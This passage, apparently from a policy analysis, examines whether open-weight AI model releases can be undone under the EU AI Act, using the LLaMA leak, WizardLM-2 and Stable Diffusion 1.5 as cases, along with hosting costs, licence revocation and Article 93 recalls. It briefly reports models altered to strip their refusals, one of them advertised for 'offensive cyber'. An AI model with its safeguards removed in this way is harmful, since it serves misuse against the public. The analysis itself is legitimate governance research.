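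Biological weaknesses change much more slowly than software ones. A virus that was dangerous in 2024 will probably still be dangerous in 2034. Developing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a browser, and people then have to manufacture it and persuade others to take it. If an old model can give useful help with a biological weapon, that help will keep most of its value for years.

The best defences are outside the model, where an attacker needs something physical. Özcan and colleagues call for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, but this protects people only if suppliers in many countries adopt it, since an attacker needs to find just one that has not.

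The evidence on biology is also harder to interpret than the evidence on hacking. Researchers can test whether a model can complete an attack on a simulated network, but both OpenAI and O'Brien and colleagues had to rely mainly on written questions as a proxy for dangerous work. A model can pass such tests and still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work, or fail some of them and still help with the step that a particular attacker finds hardest.

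A provider that wants to end an old model's systemic-risk status could therefore make a fairly good case on hacking by showing that the model, even with current tools, fails against up-to-date software. In biology, it would need to show that the model never had the dangerous knowledge or that defences have improved enough to make its help useless, and evidence that newer models know more biology would not show either.

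## How far a release can be undone

Newer models and better defences can make an old model less dangerous without any change to its weights. A provider could also try to reduce the supply of copies. Proponents of blocking exit consider this hopeless because nobody can retrieve every file. Several companies have tried since 2023, and although none got every copy back, some made their models a little harder to get.

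### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Meta did not intend to publish its first LLaMA models. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that on 24 February 2023 the company offered four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from each other, so there was no central server to shut down. By 4 March, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, one user was running the smallest model in about 22 GB of graphics memory, which a high-end gaming card can provide.

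Other people put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent on 20 March, asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl, and GitHub applied the request to the project's entire network of 403 repositories. *Legal issue(s)*, by osanseviero, announced a similar request to Hugging Face. These takedowns did not affect the torrent. Meta had limited the model to approved researchers for about a week, but in June two US senators wrote to the company that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

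Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a family of language models that its researchers released on 15 April 2024. *Introducing WizardLM-2* announced that two versions were available for download and said a third, with 70 billion weights, would follow in the coming days. Microsoft deleted the models a few hours later because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. Microsoft could still keep the 70-billion-weight version private because the team had not yet published it.

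*Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024) listed surviving copies eleven days after the release. Companies also kept the largest version running for customers. After Microsoft had withdrawn the model, OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* invited readers to try it on OctoAI's service. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page for one re-upload showed 9,808 downloads in a month. In October, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still listed the model for hosted use at $0.62 per million tokens, so people could apparently use it without owning suitable hardware.

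Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, with funding from Stability AI, and removed it almost two years later. After an early takedown request, Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* page flagged a possible ownership dispute between the two companies, but the model stayed up. Stanford researchers later identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. They had also found links to child abuse images in its training dataset.

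Runway took the model off Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after the researcher David Evan Harris asked why it was still public. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) names Civitai, a site for sharing image models, as another host.

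A community copy was on Hugging Face by 7 September, nine days after the removal. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.36 million downloads of the copy. The original address no longer worked, which inconvenienced people. In July 2025, a user called aki0327 asked for help because the download page had disappeared, and someone replied with the address of the copy.

All three models were popular or newsworthy, so people had reason to save them. A little-known model might be lost permanently if its developer deleted it, but a model with systemic-risk status is unlikely to be one.

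### Removals in 2025 and 2026

More recently, hosting sites have removed models uploaded by users. Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where anyone who could find the new pages could still use them.

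In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". Its creator had removed the model's refusals. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same creator still offered another GLM-5.3 without most of its refusals, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other people were offering similar models on the site. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one of them.

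Both cases involve altered or specialised models, and the original developers did not order the removals. The cases still matter to a provider that wants to withdraw its own model, because the provider would depend on the same sites to find and delete copies.

A closed model is much easier to withdraw. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, citing security concerns. Anthropic restored global access two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

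### What running a surviving copy costs

Withdrawing an open-weight model can still reduce its use. Fewer people will come across it if the large hubs no longer list it. Companies that need security fixes or technical support may move to a model that its provider still maintains, though criminals have less need of either. The loss of hosted services could matter more for a large model, because few people own the hardware to run it.

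WizardLM-2's largest version has 141 billion weights. Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit* page offers a compressed copy in 15 files of about 5.35 GB each, or roughly 80 GB. To run at a useful speed, the model must fit into the memory of one or more graphics processors, with room left for the text it is processing. Many data-centre processors have 80 GB, so this copy needs two of them.

Llama 3.1 405B needs considerably more. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, its weights take up

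405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 810 GB.

Compressing the weights to 4 bits each reduces their size to about 203 GB, usually with some loss of quality. As a rough figure, suppose that renting one 80 GB processor costs $3 an hour, though real prices vary with the supplier and contract length.

| Model | Memory for the weights | 80 GB processors | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B, 4 bits | 80 GB | 2 | $6 |
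| Llama 3.1 405B, 4 bits | 203 GB | 4 | $12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16 bits | 810 GB | 16 (two machines of eight) | $48 |

Processing 100,000 tokens with WizardLM-2, about the length of a short novel, costs 6 cents on OpenRouter. If every hosted service dropped the model, a user would have to rent two processors for at least an hour, at $6 an hour for the pair, and know how to set them up. Renting is cheaper than the hosted service only above about 9.7 million tokens an hour.

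Removing the hosted model would put off many casual users, but it would hardly hinder a criminal gang, which could rent enough processors to run the compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B continuously for a week for about $2,000. Cloud companies would still rent out those processors because they have many other uses. Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

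Smaller models lack even this protection. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so closing every hosted service would not affect most of its users. That may help explain why its copy was downloaded so much more than WizardLM-2's, though the two models also serve different purposes and download counts are unreliable.

If regulators pushed every hosting company to drop a model, fewer people would use it, but nobody would monitor those who still did. For an old model with few dangerous uses, it might be better to leave a well-monitored service running.

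### Whether a provider can revoke the licence

Whether a provider can later cancel everyone's permission to use a model depends on the licence it chose at release. Doing so would at least make the surviving copies unlawful.

WizardLM-2's two published versions came with the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants copyright permission that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Users who follow its terms can keep, alter and share the model after the developer deletes it. They can lose its patent permission if they sue someone for patent infringement over the licensed work, but the developer cannot end the licence just because it regrets the release. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, does not mention revocation, so a developer has slightly more room to argue that it can withdraw permission, though users could answer that they had relied on it.

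Takedown notices are better suited to leaks than to open releases. Meta had never allowed the public to share LLaMA, so it could tell GitHub that the copies were unauthorised. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* advises copyright owners to check their own licences before sending a notice, and Microsoft's licence allowed the re-uploads of WizardLM-2. Even for a leak, the legal basis for a notice is open to dispute, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. After Meta's notice, a GitHub user set out to draft a counterclaim arguing that copyright does not protect networks trained on public data.

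Meta kept more power over its later models. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaches it, and that person must then delete the weights and any versions derived from them. In 2026, Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, which makes a tool for removing models' refusals. The project then deleted its altered Llama models from the repositories it controlled, as AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports. It had no control over copies that other people had already made.

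Meta can use this power only against users who break the terms, and only if it can identify them. A hospital that follows the terms can keep its copy. If Meta reissued a version under Apache 2.0 to qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, it would give up the power over that version. The Act therefore offers lighter documentation duties to providers whose licences leave them least able to withdraw a model.

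### Withdrawal and recall under Article 93

The European Commission can require a provider to try to undo a release. Under the current text of the law, on the Commission's *Article 93* page, it can request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is necessary and appropriate. Although the law calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, according to its *Article 101* page.

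The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, which are the finished products that use models, and not for models themselves (Article 3, as the European Commission reproduces it). Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure aiming to get the system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a recall in this sense would cover a hospital's copy of a system but not a hobbyist's.

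Both definitions describe a measure by its aim, so a measure can count as a recall even if some copies survive. If the Commission and the courts apply the same idea to models, as seems likely, a provider could comply with an order by making a serious effort, even though it could not eliminate every copy.

If the Commission ordered Meta to recall Llama 3.1 405B, Meta could delete the weights from its own pages and stop any service it ran. It could ask Hugging Face and cloud companies to do the same, write to the business users it knew about, and publish a warning naming a safer replacement. It could also end the licences of users who had broken the terms. But a cloud company in Frankfurt that had kept to the terms could refuse to cooperate. The Commission would need a legal basis other than Article 93 to act against that company, because Article 93 is addressed to providers.

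An order restricting a model would be most effective before its release. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out procedures for enforcing the Act, allows urgent interim measures to keep a model off the market, even before formal proceedings open. The Commission must find a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and preliminary evidence that the provider has infringed the Act. Copies of WizardLM-2 spread within hours, so an interim order issued a day after a release would probably come too late to contain the weights.

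The Commission's power under Article 93 to request a model's withdrawal or recall is not limited to models with systemic-risk status. If Llama 3.1 405B lost that status and someone later discovered a serious danger in it, the Commission could apparently still request that Meta withdraw it, without designating it again. The article's procedure for making a provider's commitments binding, however, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

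### Reduced availability as a reason for reassessment

A provider could cite a successful withdrawal when it asks for reassessment. If the model became much harder to get after the Commission designated it, the change would be new, and the provider could support it with objective figures. How much the withdrawal would help depends on why the Commission designated the model.

If the Commission designated a model mainly because of its reach, reduced availability is directly relevant. Suppose it did so because 12,000 European businesses used the model through cloud services, and two years later those services had dropped it and only 300 businesses still ran it. The provider would have a good case for ending the designation. It would still face the presumption of high impact in Annex XIII, which, read literally, still applies after the number of users falls. The Commission might also object that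 withdrawing a model is a mitigation, and that it does not accept mitigations as grounds for rebutting the presumption. The provider could reply that reach is itself one of the criteria.

If the Commission designated the model for its capabilities, reduced availability would be a weak reason to remove the status, because the surviving copies would be as capable as before and an attacker needs only one. Reduced availability also wouldn't help if the model has the status because of its training compute, since the provider then apparently has no right to reassessment.

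The Commission should not accept the deletion of the provider's page as proof that a release has been undone. Runway's page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been gone for more than a year when the community copy showed 2.36 million downloads. The relevant figure is the total supply of the model, including copies the provider did not authorise.

Some of what a provider does to withdraw a model is easy to check. According to its *Article 91* page, the European Commission can ask the provider for documents and information, such as download records, hosting contracts and letters to companies that still offer the model. Article 91 does not let the Commission demand the same records from an independent host, so for hosts it would have to rely on cooperation and public information. It could search the main hubs, check the catalogues of hosted services and buy access to confirm that a listed model runs.

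Searching by name would miss some copies. For example, OctoAI offered WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model it was based on. The Commission could instead compare digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from the contents of a file. Identical files have identical fingerprints, but compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its fingerprint. Research on tracing a model's origins could help identify altered copies, but Casper and colleagues list it among the field's open problems. The Commission should also repeat its searches over several months, since users may upload a model again after a site deletes it.

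None of these methods can count the copies on private computers. But the Commission could establish that few companies still offer a model and that using it now takes more money and skill. Those findings might be enough to end a designation based on the number of businesses that depend on the model.
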